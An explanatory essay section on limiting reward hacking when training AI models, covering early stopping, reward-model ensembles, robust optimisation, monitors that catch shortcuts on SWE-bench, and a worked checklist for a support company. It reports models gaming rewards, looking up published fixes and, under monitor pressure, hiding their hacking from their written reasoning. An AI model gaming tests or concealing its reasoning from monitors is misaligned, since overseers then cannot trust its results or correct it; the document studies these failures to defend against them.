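An organisation that knows its measure is imperfect can limit how much it optimises the machine against that measure. It can stop training early or use the KL penalty, which *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes as the standard bound on reward hacking. But a penalty of a given size does not protect against rare, enormous errors in the score, and Gao and colleagues found that the penalty achieved no more than stopping sooner.

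The difficulty is knowing when to stop, since the training reward usually keeps rising. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, it peaked at or near the end. They propose a signal that needs no outside judge:

1. Put the rubric in the model's instructions and have it answer some questions.
2. Remove the rubric and calculate how probable the model now finds those same answers.
3. Repeat this during training, and stop when the answers are no longer becoming more probable.

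A model that has learned the rubric's requirements should answer in much the same way whether or not it sees the rubric. In each run, this signal peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. It is much cheaper than consulting three frontier models at every check, but the evidence comes from only four runs. Because the signal measures how well the model has learned the rubric, it can't be used to detect that the rubric leaves out accuracy.

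### Several graders, or several possible goals

A policy can learn to exploit mistakes peculiar to a single reward model. An organisation can instead train several and score each answer by its lowest rating. Suppose three reward models rate a correct fix 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60, and confident wrong advice 0.90, 0.50 and 0.40. Using the first model alone would favour the wrong advice, but using the lowest ratings favours the correct fix, which scores 0.60 against 0.40.

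In Coste and colleagues' experiment with a quarter of the labels wrong, cautious combinations of this kind nearly eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling. In reinforcement learning, the combinations reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it.

The method fails when the reward models make the same mistake. If all three had rated the wrong advice above 0.85, the lowest rating would still have favoured it. For this reason, combining reward models reduces reward hacking but does not end it, as Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?*. Combining models that were pretrained separately worked better than combining models that differed only in their later training. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) similarly distinguishes random errors in AI judges, which make results inconsistent, from systematic errors, which bias them. Asking one judge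 the same question ten times helps with random errors but not with a bias towards confident answers.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take caution further. They consider every possible goal that has a given correlation r with the proxy across the starting policy's behaviour, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. Whatever the true goal is within that set, the improvement over the starting policy is at least

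rP − √(1 − r²) × √(D − P²)

Here P is how far the new policy raises the average proxy score, and D measures how far its behaviour has moved from the starting policy's. Both P and the improvement are in standard deviations. The formula's value rises with P, but the penalty for drift is larger when the proxy is less well correlated with the goal.

In Gans's example of the three replies, the proxy scored the rare wrong advice slightly higher than the correct fix, although its correlation with true quality was 0.88.

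| New policy | P | D | Guaranteed change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the correct fix | 0.97 | 1.04 | At least 0.70 better |
| Always give the wrong advice | 1.25 | 49 | Could be about 2.2 worse |

D is large for the wrong advice because the starting policy gives that advice only 2 percent of the time. The cautious policy therefore favours the correct fix, even though nobody specified that the other advice is wrong.

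In five simulated environments, Liu and colleagues' policies had better worst-case results than those from an earlier method with a simpler drift penalty. This was expected, since worst-case performance was the objective, but their average results were also higher and steadier over a wide range of correlations.

An organisation needs a good estimate of the correlation r to use the method, which requires a sample of cases where it knows the true quality. If the company believed the correlation was 0.99, the guarantee for the wrong advice would look much less alarming. The method also offers no guarantee for behaviour that the starting policy never shows, so a cautious policy will avoid such behaviour, including both new ways to cheat and new ways to solve a customer's problem.

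### Better graders

The remedies above limit the damage from a flawed grader. An organisation can also improve the grader, for example by fitting its rubric to actual outcomes, as Quinn and colleagues did. Their rubric passed slightly fewer failed customer-service conversations than a general-purpose judge. It also ranked the results of online shopping tasks slightly more accurately, but the judge's scores were slightly closer to the true ones.

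Quinn and colleagues argue that the two kinds of mistake should be weighted differently. Failing a good attempt leads to a retry, while passing a bad one can send a broken assistant to customers. Because the rubric is ordinary text, a person can see which criterion led to a mistake and correct that criterion. The evidence is limited because one 7-billion-parameter model served as both agent and judge.

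Real outcomes can be hard to interpret. The Qwen Team examined records of software engineers working with a coding assistant. After the opening request, 20.0 percent of the engineers' messages expressed dissatisfaction and only 3.5 percent expressed approval. The rest were neutral, usually because the engineer had moved on to the next job. The support desk can therefore learn much more from a complaint than from silence.

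A grader that works today may stop working as the model finds new shortcuts, so the Qwen Team kept updating theirs. The model's task was to repair software, and a program recorded every command the model ran and every file or web page it opened. A monitor searched these records for shortcuts, such as looking up the published fix, and lowered the reward when it found one. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer read a sample of new attempts, and any new shortcut that kept recurring was added to those the monitor searched for.

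The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench, as percentages of all attempts.

| Result | Trained without the monitor | Trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests with a shortcut | 28.57 | 0.56 |
| Passed the tests without a shortcut | 40.22 | 60.53 |
| Passed the tests altogether | 68.79 | 61.09 |

Someone who looked only at the total would have chosen the model that trained without the monitor.

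These figures come from the same monitor that the researchers used in training. If the model had learned a trick that the monitor missed, attempts using that trick would have counted as honest. A monitor that was not used in training, or people reading a random sample of the "honest" passes, would give a better estimate. The 20-point improvement in honest passes is too large to dismiss, but it could include some undetected shortcuts.

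### Watching the model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that reading this reasoning was a much better way to detect reward hacking than watching the model's actions alone. They then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. With enough of this training, the model kept hacking the reward but stopped revealing it in its reasoning.

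The monitor's verdict is also a measure, and training against it rewards whatever earns a good verdict, including hiding the cheating. An organisation can therefore use the monitor to learn about cheating, but training the model on the results risks making the monitor less informative. The organisation can use the findings to repair the test or the reward. Giving the model permission to exploit a test, as Anthropic did, does not fix the test.

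The Qwen Team's monitor examined the model's actions instead of its reasoning, because a web search is harder to hide than a sentence left out of the reasoning. But the training still rewarded any shortcut the monitor could not detect, which is another reason for an independent check.

### A checklist for the support desk

The support company cannot use all these methods and doesn't need to. Before it trains the next version of its assistant, it should at least write down four decisions.

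| Decision | The support desk's answer |
|---|---|
| Which measure trains the assistant? | The forecast of whether a customer will come back, with a penalty for drift. Passing a ticket to Maria costs nothing. |
| Which measure checks it? | The number of correct fixes for 200 old tickets with known solutions, all kept out of training |
| Who reviews samples? | Maria and a colleague who did not help to design the reward. They mark the 200 replies without seeing the forecast, then read the 50 replies with the highest scores. |
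| What stops training? | A clear fall in the number of correct fixes, or a single reply that threatens a customer or asks for a password |

The reviewers read the highest-scoring replies because training will produce more like them. A random sample is less likely to include a rare fault. If 1 percent of replies contain the fault, a random sample of 50 will not include it about 60 percent of the time.

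Suppose Maria and her colleague mark the replies after every 100 training steps. At step 200, the assistant fixes 162 of the 200 old tickets. By step 300, the forecast has improved, but the assistant fixes only 150. It has gained 8 tickets that it failed before and lost 20 that it used to fix. If gains and losses were equally likely, the chance of at least 20 losses in these 28 changes would be less than 2 percent, so the company stops the training.

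The company returns to the version from step 200 and gives it to a small share of its customers. A month later, staff phone 200 of them and 200 customers who still have the old assistant. If 75 percent of the old assistant's customers say their problem is solved, a difference of less than about 8 points between the groups could easily be chance. To detect a difference of 4 points, the company would have to phone about four times as many people.

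Meanwhile, the engineers read the 20 lost tickets. If most of the replies recommend reinstalling the software, the forecast probably scores that advice too highly, and they can correct it. They also set aside 200 new tickets before training again, because they have already used the old ones to choose a version.
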